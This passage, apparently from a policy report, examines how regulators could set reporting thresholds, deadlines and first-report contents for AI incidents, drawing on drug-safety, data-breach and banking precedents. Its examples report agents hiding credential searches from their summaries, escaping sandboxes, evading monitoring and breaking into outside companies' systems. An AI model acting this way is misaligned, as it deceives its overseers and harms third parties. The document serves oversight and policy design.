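A high PRR is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the drug caused the reaction. Evans and colleagues tried their method on the 15 drugs new to the British market that had attracted the most reports. Of the 481 signals it produced, 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' diseases, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The European Medicines Agency's guidance, *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I*, recommends using such ratios together with other clinical and statistical summaries.

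An AI authority could calculate the same ratio from the reports it receives about different models. It wouldn't need to know how many tasks each model performs, a number that a developer might want to keep secret. But a PRR can only show that one model differs from the others. If every developer's agents started searching for credentials, none of them would stand out.

### Sorting AI events by how common they are

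FDA's categories suggest different triggers for different kinds of AI behaviour.

| Kind of event | Example | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| Should never happen | An agent breaks into another company's system | After the first case |
| Uncommon in ordinary work | An agent gets around a block on internet access | After a few cases in a set period |
| Common and usually harmless | An agent leaves a credential search out of its summary | When the rate rises well above the published one |

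To compare a case with a published rate, each developer would need something like an investigator brochure for each model, listing its known misbehaviour, how severe it is, how often it happens and in what setting. Developers already publish some of these figures, such as how often Anthropic's models used credentials from outside a weakened sandbox. The brochure would need separate rates for tests and for ordinary work, since the two can differ greatly.

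Entries should be as specific as FDA requires. In Example B, an entry might read "searches for credentials it was not given, but does not use them, in 0.04% of internal coding tasks". If an agent then used a credential it found, the event would be more severe than the entry describes and therefore unexpected. The reporting form could have a field for stating which entry the event goes beyond and how, which might prevent some of the useless reports that Jarow and colleagues found.

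An AI rule should differ from FDA's in one respect. During a drug trial, a sponsor doesn't have to send an urgent report about an individual reaction that the investigator's brochure lists, even a fatal one. FDA can accept this because it has reviewed the trial and can stop it. Most AI authorities have no comparable power over a model that a developer uses internally. A developer should therefore have to report a break-in even if it has already listed break-ins as something the model sometimes does.

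### Example B as a rate

Suppose the developer's previous model searched for a credential and left the search out of its summary in 40 of 100,000 tasks, or 0.04%. A new version handles 2,500 tasks a week and does this at three times that rate. The table shows the cases the developer would see if they arrived at a steady pace.

| Time since release | Tasks | Cases | Cases expected at the old rate | Ratio of new rate to old | 95% interval |
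|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,500 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 to 9.7 |
| 2 weeks | 5,000 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 to 7.1 |
| 4 weeks | 10,000 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 to 5.7 |

A regulator could adapt the cut-offs for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and require a report when there are at least three cases, the rate has at least doubled, and the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval is above 1. The developer would then report after two weeks. The developer should set the dates for these comparisons in advance, because if it checked every day, chance alone would eventually produce an alarming result.

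The rule suggested earlier, a report after three incidents in 90 days, would work badly here. Even at the old rate, a model handling 2,500 tasks a week would produce about 13 incidents in 90 days, so the developer would have to report a model that was behaving as usual. A fixed count makes sense only for behaviour so rare that three incidents would be surprising.

The rate can rise without the model getting worse. Suppose both versions search for a credential without disclosing the search in 0.4% of tasks where a key is missing, and in no others. If 10% of the old version's tasks lacked a key, its overall rate would be 0.04%. If engineers trust the new version with messier work, and 30% of its tasks lack a key, its rate would be 0.12%, which would explain the whole increase. Monitoring that caught three times as many of the searches could have the same effect.

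The developer can test these explanations by giving the same tasks to both versions. AI is easier to study than drugs in this respect, because a drug company can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The developer should count cases the same way for both versions and report on time even if the test isn't finished.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

**Developers have no ready-made control group.** Drug trial sponsors usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, but engineers choose which model to use for each task. Rerunning old tasks partly solves this if the developer can recreate the original files, tools and network access. However, a model might recognize the rerun as a test and behave better than the first time.

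**Models change quickly.** A developer may change a model, its instructions or its tools every month, whereas a drug's formula stays the same through years of trials and sales. In the example above, two weeks was long enough to detect a threefold increase. For behaviour a tenth as common, four weeks would produce only about one case, and the developer might replace the model before it had enough cases to compare. Pooling several versions would provide more cases but could hide which version caused the problem. A better approach is to rerun a fixed set of tasks on every new version and apply the old rates to it only if the results are similar.

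**Copies of a model tend to fail together.** Unlike patients, whose bodies differ, all copies of a model have the same weights. If all six cases in the first two weeks came from two projects with the same faulty setup, the developer has found one problem, and the interval in the table, which is valid only for independent cases, is much too narrow. Anthropic's twenty visa applications are a similar example.

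Because copies of a model share the same weights, a single case is more informative than a single patient's reaction to a drug. If one copy breaks into a system after reading a certain instruction, other copies that read the same instruction may do so too, perhaps thousands on the same day. A disaster could happen before the developer has a reliable estimate of the rate, so events with severe consequences should require a report after the first case, even if the developer isn't sure how rare they are.

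Criminals could use a published list of a model's weaknesses to decide what to try, whereas publishing the rate of heart attacks doesn't make them more common. For example, if the list shows that a model sometimes uses passwords it finds, an attacker could leave one where the model will find it. Developers should give the authority the full list and publish a version without the details that would help an attacker.

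Past rates are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. A model might refuse every request for help with a weapon for months, until somebody finds a working jailbreak and posts it online. The rate could then go from zero to hundreds of cases in a day. One confirmed case of a model giving serious help with a weapon should therefore be reportable immediately, because it shows that a working method exists, and other people may already have it.

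## When the clock starts and what the first report says

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than it seems, because the due date also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose one law gives a developer 15 days from the first alert, and another gives it 72 hours from the day a company committee concludes that an incident occurred. If the committee reaches that conclusion four weeks after the alert, the report is due later under the 72-hour law.

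### Four places to start the clock

Some invented dates for Example C show the difference. The contractor's account is active on the weights server on March 2, 2027. On March 3 an automated check finds that the traffic logs are missing. On March 4 the developer learns that the contractor was on a plane during the session, so somebody else used the account. On March 24 the company's incident committee formally concludes that a thief copied the weights. The table counts the 72-hour limit from each possible start.

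| The clock starts with | Start | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The event | March 2 | March 5 |
| Discovery of the missing logs | March 3 | March 6 |
| Facts that support a reasonable belief | March 4 | March 7 |
| The company's formal determination | March 24 | March 27 |

Nobody can manipulate the date of the event, but the developer may not know the event has happened. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false police tip, so a 72-hour limit counted from the event would have expired long before anyone could meet it.

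Starting the clock at discovery is fairer, provided the law specifies what the developer has to discover. California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident itself, so finding a gap in the logs may not start it.

Starting the clock at a formal determination invites delay because the company chooses when to make it. The company can wait for the full forensic report, ask for a second opinion or put the matter on next month's agenda, and each step looks like diligence. New York nearly adopted this rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which tied the 72-hour deadline solely to the developer's determination. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever developers "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred.

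The final act includes both starting points for the clock, joined by "or", and doesn't specify that the earlier one counts. A developer could argue that the clock doesn't start until it makes its own determination, but that reading would make the belief clause pointless, so a court would probably reject it.

### The deadlines for AI developers

| Rule | The clock starts when | First report due within |
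|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Both states, if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | 24 hours |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
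| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days |
| 2025 proposal for a national-security incident regime | The developer discovers an event that weakens its written safety claims | 24 hours |

The 24-hour notice can go to an office other than the one that receives ordinary reports. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to tell "an authority" suited to the incident, which could be the police. In New York, the developer must still report to the new state office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

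The EU periods come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A theft of model weights has a shorter deadline than a death, so the periods don't depend only on severity. The deadline for a theft may be shorter because officials may still be able to limit the damage.

In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the June draft of the AI Incident Reporting Act would also make a reasonable belief enough to require a report. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress turn the state laws into a national framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that the existing rules don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Their deadlines also differ, so Congress would have to choose between 15 days and 72 hours.

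### How long a company may investigate first

European data-protection law gives an organization 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets "aware" as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. After an alert, the organization may carry out "a short period of investigation", during which it doesn't yet count as aware. The Board doesn't specify a number of days, but it expects the investigation to start as soon as possible and to run beyond a short period only in exceptional cases. An organization that is slow to investigate can violate its duty to notify if the breach turns out to be real.

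Reasonable certainty may be hard to reach in Example C, where the evidence may never be conclusive. The EDPB's guidelines cover a similar case, in which an organization loses an unencrypted USB key and can't tell whether anyone has read it. The organization must notify anyway, because it is certain it has lost the data, and the clock starts when it notices the loss. An AI rule could likewise start the clock when the developer notices something it can be certain of, such as an unexplained session on a weights server.

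The full risk assessment doesn't postpone the deadline. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably can't delay notification while they carry one out. In February 2026, the EDPB supported the proposed extension to 96 hours, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, but a longer limit would not change the meaning of "aware".

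Under a rule the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The commission's examples of unreasonable delay include deliberately postponing a meeting of the board committee responsible for the decision beyond the time it normally takes to convene. If an AI developer went public and its best model was then stolen, it might have to tell investors before it had to report the theft to California.

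The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires a company to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective. A company that isn't sure can investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days. After that, the commission treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found, even if its own investigation hasn't found it yet.

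The newest American precedent, the reporting requirement in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is not yet in force. Companies in sectors such as energy and health care will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in 2024, and explained that reaching a reasonable belief should usually take hours, not days, and should be left to technical experts rather than executives. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The White House received the rule on October 1, 2026 and was still reviewing it on November 10. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer incidents.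 Khan notes that, four years after the act passed, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident, and a precise deadline is of little use without one.

For AI signals, the product-safety approach seems the best of these. A government that wants reports at a 1% probability can't wait for reasonable certainty, or even a reasonable belief. It could start an investigation period at the first alert, set a maximum length for each kind of signal, and require a report at the end unless the developer has brought the probability below the threshold. The 20-business-day limit suggested earlier for Example A works this way. A few days would suit Example C better, because a thief could already be using the weights.

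### What goes in the first report

A short deadline is reasonable only if the developer can file an incomplete report. The EU Code requires an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. The developer can leave the root cause analysis for a later report but must record which other details are missing.

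The state laws are less suited to uncertain evidence. The forms in California and New York must ask for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons it "qualifies as a critical safety incident". A developer that is only 30% sure that an incident qualifies has no obvious way to answer the last question. In the text published by the New York State Senate, as in California's law, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A company could therefore file a first report on time that understates the incident and never correct it under this clause. The securities rule requires an amendment within four business days once missing information becomes available.

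A first report on an ambiguous signal should contain five things. In Example C, the developer might write the following on March 9, before it has recovered any network records:

- **Facts observed.** Somebody used a contractor's account for 40 minutes on a server that holds a complete copy of the company's best model. The outbound traffic logs for that period are missing. The contractor was on a plane.
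- **Estimated probability and its basis.** The company puts the chance of theft at about 67%. Missing logs alone would suggest 9.1%, the figure calculated earlier for a developer with reliable logging. The company judges that a login by someone other than the contractor is 20 times as likely in a theft as in a harmless session, which raises the odds from about 1 to 10 to about 2 to 1.
- **Rival explanations.** A colleague may have borrowed the password for routine work, and the logging software may have failed independently.
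- **Work under way.** Engineers are recovering traffic counts from the network switches, which would show a large transfer. Security staff are tracing the device that logged in and asking the contractor's colleagues about the password.
- **Next update.** March 12, when the company expects the traffic counts.

The probability is the item most likely to worry lawyers, since it may look foolish later. But officials can use it to decide which of ten reports to read first. An official who doubts the factor of 20 can use 5 instead, which gives a probability of about 33%, and the case is still urgent.

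The date of the next update should depend on when new evidence will arrive. Four weeks is a sensible maximum but a poor choice here. The EDPB's guidelines recommend that the authority and the organization agree on how and when the organization will provide the remaining information.

Standard forms can help officials connect reports from different companies. Organizations using CISA's new form, still voluntary for most, describe techniques in a vocabulary that security staff already share, so that the agency can spot related attacks. The European Commission published a template for AI incidents on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template lacks a field to show whether a report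 is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, an official could mistake an early guess for a conclusion.

### Example C from the first alert to the closing report

The table continues the invented story. It assumes that the developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in Europe, that the thief did copy the weights, and that somebody is later hurt. Without an injury, the two state columns would stay empty.

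| Date in 2027 | What happens | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A check finds the logs missing | Nothing due | Nothing due | Clock arguably starts |
| March 4 | The developer learns that the contractor was on a plane | Nothing due | Nothing due | Five days start at the latest |
| March 9 | The developer files its first report in Europe | Nothing due | Nothing due | Initial report due |
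| March 12 | Traffic counts show that 1 terabyte left the server, the size of the whole model | Nothing due | Nothing due | Promised update |
| March 24 | The committee formally concludes that a thief copied the weights | Nothing due | Nothing due | No new deadline |
| April 6 | The search for the thief continues | Nothing due | Nothing due | Intermediate report due |
| April 20 | Police tell the developer that a hacker used the stolen model to sabotage a factory, badly injuring a worker | 15 days start; 24 hours if more injuries are imminent | 72 hours start; 24 hours if more injuries are imminent | 15 days start for the injury |
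| April 23 | The developer files in New York | No report due yet | Report due | No report due yet |
| May 4–5 | The developer files in California and Europe | Report due May 5 | Optional amendment | Intermediate report due May 4; report on the injury due May 5 |
| June 1 | The developer is still replacing its logging system | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Intermediate report due |
| June 15 | The developer finishes its security fixes | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Incident resolved; 60 days start |
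| August 14 | The developer files its closing report | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Final report due |

The European date is more certain than the Code's main text suggests, because the glossary defines exfiltration of weights to include "access or transfer" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor. Once the developer knows that an outsider used the account to reach the files, it doesn't need to establish that any were transferred. If a colleague with permission had borrowed the password, the definition might not apply.

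The European authority hears of the theft 45 days before New York and 57 days before California, unless the 24-hour rule applies. Both states wait for an injury, which delays their reports by far more than the 12 days between their deadlines.

The Code counts an incident as resolved when the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the risk. The developer doesn't need to have caught the thief, so it can treat an incident as resolved even if the missing logs are never found and it still doesn't know what happened. The developer must keep the documents for at least five years.

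The story could also have ended on March 12, if a colleague had admitted borrowing the password and the counters had shown almost no traffic. The developer would then tell the European authority that there had been no theft. The EDPB's guidelines similarly let an organization amend its notice if it finds the USB key misfiled in a drawer.

### How companies gain time they shouldn't have

A developer could delay its report by restarting the clock with every new finding. The developer in Example C could say on March 12 that it had only just discovered the theft, and say so again on March 24. An authority can prevent this by tying the deadline to the first alert and treating later findings as updates. The authority also needs the original alert with its timestamp, so the developer should record when each person learned each fact.

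A company can also split one event into several, each too small to report. OpenAI's staff handled the alert of June 27, 2026 and the outage of early July separately, apparently without meaning to hide anything, but the effect was much the same as splitting the event on purpose. Combining events can also cause delay if a company holds back the first report until it has collected the others. The Code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report only if it meets the deadline for the first. The EDPB is more lenient and sometimes accepts a late notice covering several similar breaches, if they involve the same type of data, compromised in the same way within a short time.

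A company can also keep a finding among junior staff, so that nobody whose knowledge counts has a reasonable belief. New York's clock starts when the "developer" learns the facts, but the act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, though a developer could dispute this for an engineer who saw only part of the evidence. The product-safety rules are clearer. They treat a company as having received information once it reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance, and ordinarily allow five working days for it to reach the person responsible for reporting. Under that test, OpenAI would have had the information by June 27, when on-call staff traced the alert to the agents' message board.

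The same problem arises with outside firms, such as a cloud company that hosts the weights or an independent evaluator that runs the tests. Under European data-protection law, a contractor that handles data must tell its client about a breach without undue delay and without first assessing the risk. The client counts as aware once the contractor tells it. AI developers could put the same duty in their contracts with outside firms. Otherwise, the cloud company in Example C might spend three weeks deciding whether to report a missing log before the developer's clock started.

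## What false alarms cost and how to contain them

A developer that reports within days of an alert will often report something harmless, such as the borrowed password that might explain Example C.

### Who pays for a false alarm

The developer spends staff time and legal fees on a report that others may then use against it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Even if the suspected danger doesn't exist, the report may reveal a real lapse, such as logs that nobody was checking.

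If a report leaks, customers and investors may react before the developer can show that it was a false alarm. California's *SB 53* reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to protect the summaries of internal-use risks. These rules don't stop a hacker, who could learn a lot from a report that describes a new jailbreak or the layout of a weights server, even if the alarm was false. An authority could limit the damage by asking only for what it needs to judge urgency and inspecting the rest at the developer's offices.

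A false alarm can also hurt the person it names. Banks once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former majority leader of the US Senate, for money laundering. In Example C, the contractor could lose work over a theft that someone else committed or that never happened.

False alarms take officials' time away from investigating dangerous signals. False alarms harm the public only if officials pass them on. A power company that has received ten mistaken warnings about stolen models may ignore the eleventh. Officials should therefore want stronger evidence before they issue a public warning than before they accept a confidential report.

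### The arithmetic of overload

Suppose developers notice 1,000 signals a year, of which 10 (1%) reflect real dangers. Their screening catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 signals. The authority then receives 108 reports, of which 99 are false alarms and only 9, about 8%, concern real dangers.

The table shows how the mix changes as the threshold falls. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that a false alarm costs $200,000 and a report on a real danger saves $20 million. All the screening rates are invented.

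| Screening | Real dangers reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly passes 1% | 5 | 10 | 34% | $98 million |
| Medium: catches 90%, wrongly passes 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% | $160 million |
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly passes 50% | 9.9 | 495 | 2% | $99 million |
| None: developers report everything | 10 | 990 | 1% | $2 million |

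Medium screening saves the most, even though more than nine in ten of its reports are false alarms. An authority that judged rules only by their share of false alarms would choose strict screening and miss half of the dangers.

The 2% in the loose row is above a 1% reporting threshold, but it is an average over all reports. Moving from medium to loose screening adds 396 false alarms and only 0.9 real dangers, so just 0.2% of the additional reports involve a real danger, which is well below the threshold. An authority deciding whether a rule is too broad should therefore look at the weakest kind of report the rule requires.

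These savings also assume that officials can follow up every report. If they can't, a rule that makes developers report more dangers can cause officials to find fewer. Suppose officials have time for only 108 reports a year. Under medium screening, they can examine every report and find 9 real dangers. Under loose screening, they receive about 505 reports, and if they choose 108 at random, they find about 2 real dangers.

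Choosing reports at random is the worst case, though. If each report included the developer's estimate of the probability of danger, officials could start with the same 108 reports they would have received under medium screening. They would still find the 9 dangers and lose only the time spent sorting the reports.

### How banks came to report too much

Since 1996, American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. They already had to report every cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals avoided that rule by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. The newer report covers anything a bank finds suspicious. Lawmakers left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't plan around it and banks would have to keep learning how money laundering works.

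Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how such a system can fail:

1. The bank pays to check a transaction and gets a signal, high or low, which is usually right but never certain.
2. The bank either reports the transaction or doesn't. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so officials see that the transaction was reported but not how suspicious it looked.
3. Officials decide how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. Because investigations are expensive, they concentrate on whichever group is more likely to contain laundering.
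4. If they uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank. They never fine it for reporting an honest customer.

We can apply this model to the overload example. Of 1,000 transactions, 10 are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. It gives a high signal for 108 transactions, 9 of them laundering, and a low signal for 892, 1 of them laundering. Suppose a check costs $50, a report costs $100, and officials investigate about 74% of reported transactions and 1% of unreported ones. In the model, these rates are the best division of effort for one particular cost of investigation.

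A transaction with a low signal has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the chance that officials would find out is 1 in 100. If the fine is F, not reporting the transaction costs the bank an average of F / 89,200. When F exceeds $8.92 million, this is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transaction. When F is below about $680,000, the bank would do better not to check transactions at all. Between the two amounts, it checks every transaction and reports only the 108 suspicious ones.

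In that middle range, officials carry out about 89 investigations and uncover 6.7 cases of laundering on average. If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, the reports no longer help officials choose which ones to investigate. The same number of investigations then uncovers only 0.9 cases, as many as if the bank had reported nothing, and the bank has spent $150,000 on checks and reports.

Takáts found evidence from the United States that fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and other deposit-takers increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of laundering stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report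 transactions regardless of how suspicious they are.

This evidence is suggestive at best. It consists of a few national totals, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as their shift in focus to terrorism cases after September 2001. Investigators also use bank reports in fraud and tax cases that never appear as money-laundering prosecutions.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence, from Italy, and reaches a different result. It compares banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts, who also predicts that moderate pressure produces useful reports and that only excessive pressure ruins them.

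American filings of suspicious activity reports grew from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Nobody has a good measure of how many are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their 2017 filings and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4%. That probably understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

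In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators tried to discourage defensive filing. They told banks that a transaction close to $10,000 is not suspicious for that reason alone, and that the rules don't require a bank to document why it decided not to file. A bank that has to write a long justification for not filing may find it easier to file. AI regulators should consider the same risk before they require developers to explain in detail why they didn't report each signal.

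### What the AI offices have received

Reports about AI models are so rare that a single one makes the news. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. By mid-September it had not reported two other incidents, one in which its agents used a German website as a message board and another in which they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation.

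For a while, outsiders couldn't tell what OpenAI had reported. When journalists asked about the German website, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Hennis took this to mean a report about the website (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026), but Euractiv's later account contradicts that.

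The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also work on research funding, innovation policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Office is now also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents on other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

California's first official account of its incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may be short, since state officials decided that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Cal OES has at least one specialist on its staff, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53. The study lists how to sort incident information among the state's important early decisions.

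New York's office has no track record, because the state's reporting duty also begins on January 1. Its caseload will depend on how many developers treat a reasonable belief as enough to file a report.

### Could a few developers overwhelm an office?

A few companies can still produce a great many reports. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. The total was still growing. Most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave.

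Developers run so many tests that even a low rate of worrying behavior produces many incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test whose tasks could not be solved without escaping. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts. Ordinary tests would produce far fewer attempts per run, but companies run many more of them.

Suppose a law made 30,000 such incidents reportable in a year. If each report took half an hour to read, eight people could read them all. If each also took two days to investigate, an AI office would need about 270 people. So the office could probably read all the reports but not investigate them all.

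California also accepts reports from the public through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the number of developers doesn't limit how many reports the office receives. After a widely reported incident, thousands of people might submit the same news story.

Whether developers will file defensively depends partly on the fines. Under the costs assumed earlier, a developer facing New York's maximum fines would report only signals with at least a several percent chance of real danger, so it has little reason to report everything. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. If a $200,000 report would certainly avert a fine of that size whenever the danger was real, the company should report signals with a chance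 of real danger as low as 0.013%, or 1 in 7,500.

Fines will rarely be that large or that certain. If the penalty for staying silent about a real danger averages $15 million, counting the cases where the company isn't caught, the company's threshold is 1.3%, close to the 1% used for society as a whole. OpenAI's current choice of what to report in Europe looks more like a narrow reading of the law than defensive filing.

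### Remedies for over-reporting

Takáts recommends lower fines, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider how each report makes the others less useful, and the government could return the money to the industry. A fee would be a mistake for AI while officials still learn of serious incidents from journalists and security researchers. But the argument for lower fines is worth remembering after a disaster, when legislators will want to raise them. Officials also investigate failures to report more thoroughly as a danger grows, so companies face more pressure to report even if fines stay the same.

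A better remedy for AI is to include an estimated probability in each first report, as recommended earlier. In Takáts's model, the banks' reports lose their value because officials can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Some developers might write "5%" on everything, so the authority should compare estimates with outcomes. If a developer has filed 40 reports at 5%, about 2 should have turned out to be real. With so few cases, the comparison would reveal only gross exaggeration.

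Severity tiers let officials respond quickly to the worst possibilities. A report's tier should depend on how much harm the danger would do if real, and how soon, not on how likely it is. Otherwise, a 5% chance that someone stole a company's best model could rank below a near-certain but trivial fault. A developer may try to put an embarrassing signal in a low tier, so the law should assign the main kinds of event to tiers in advance.

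A short first notice reduces everyone's work, but it can encourage defensive filing. FinCEN estimated that a suspicious activity report took a bank half an hour to three hours. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a report from $100 to $10 would lower the fine at which the bank reports everything from $8.92 million to $892,000. An AI authority that simplifies its form should therefore watch for a rise in weak reports.

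Developers could send minor signals in periodic batches, like the yearly list suggested earlier for log gaps on less important servers. But a quarterly batch would delay each signal by about six weeks on average, whereas OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems two weeks after the June alert. Batches are safe only for behaviour that has stopped, reached nobody outside the company and left nobody else with a copy of anything dangerous.

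Developers can also share weaker signals voluntarily under the federal guidance of October 2026. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up voluntary channels for sharing such events with three agencies. Aviation provides a precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim. They also explain that an authority shouldn't simply delete duplicate reports, because these can add details. In the agency's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

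Feedback would help developers learn what officials need. A bank in Takáts's model hears from the government only when it has failed to report something, so it learns to report more. An AI authority could tell each developer every quarter which reports led to action, which were useless and what was missing. But a developer might use that feedback to stop reporting whatever officials had ignored. Officials could check for this with a random sample of unreported signals. A sample of 50 from the 892 in the overload example would have only a 6% chance of including the one real danger, but it would show whether the developer was screening honestly.

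The law should also promise not to punish a developer because a report proves unfounded. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by recognizing that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes, but that doesn't prevent a plaintiff from using the facts in the report. Protection can also encourage defensive filing. Banks file so readily partly because they face no fine for reporting an honest customer. For AI, protection still seems right while reports are so scarce, provided it covers only reports made in good faith and not any misconduct they reveal.

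### Too many reports or too few

The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad definitions will produce so many reports that serious ones are missed. Experience with banks and drug trials supports that fear. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues call excessive reporting a "crucial shortcoming" that any anti-money-laundering system should address. Thousands of incidents are now under review at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same problem could arise with AI if a law required a report for every odd action by an agent.

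Others think governments will hear about too few incidents. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the AI Act covered the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents. California's government has moved towards this view. In November it recommended expanding incident reports after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

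The same recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. That power would make reports more useful because officials could act on them, but a mistaken shutdown might cost a developer and its customers far more than $200,000. To keep developers from withholding weak signals, the state would need to require much stronger evidence for a shutdown than for a report.

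For now, the evidence supports the worry that there will be too few reports. Europe's AI Office has one publicly confirmed report from OpenAI of a break-in, while outsiders discovered other incidents themselves. An office that never receives a false alarm has probably set its threshold too high. A legislature could lower the threshold in steps, starting with break-ins and unauthorized access to weights, and check after six months how many reports of each kind proved useful.

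## How a duty to report changes what developers look for

Most of the laws and bills above require a developer to report once it discovers, knows or believes something, but leave it largely free to decide which tests to run and which records to search. A developer that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to run those tests or search those records.

### When ignorance pays

Suppose a test is worth v to the developer, because the results help it improve or sell the model, and costs k to run. The chance of a reportable finding is q, and reporting one costs the developer D in legal fees, delays and bad publicity. The developer runs the test if

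v > k + qD.

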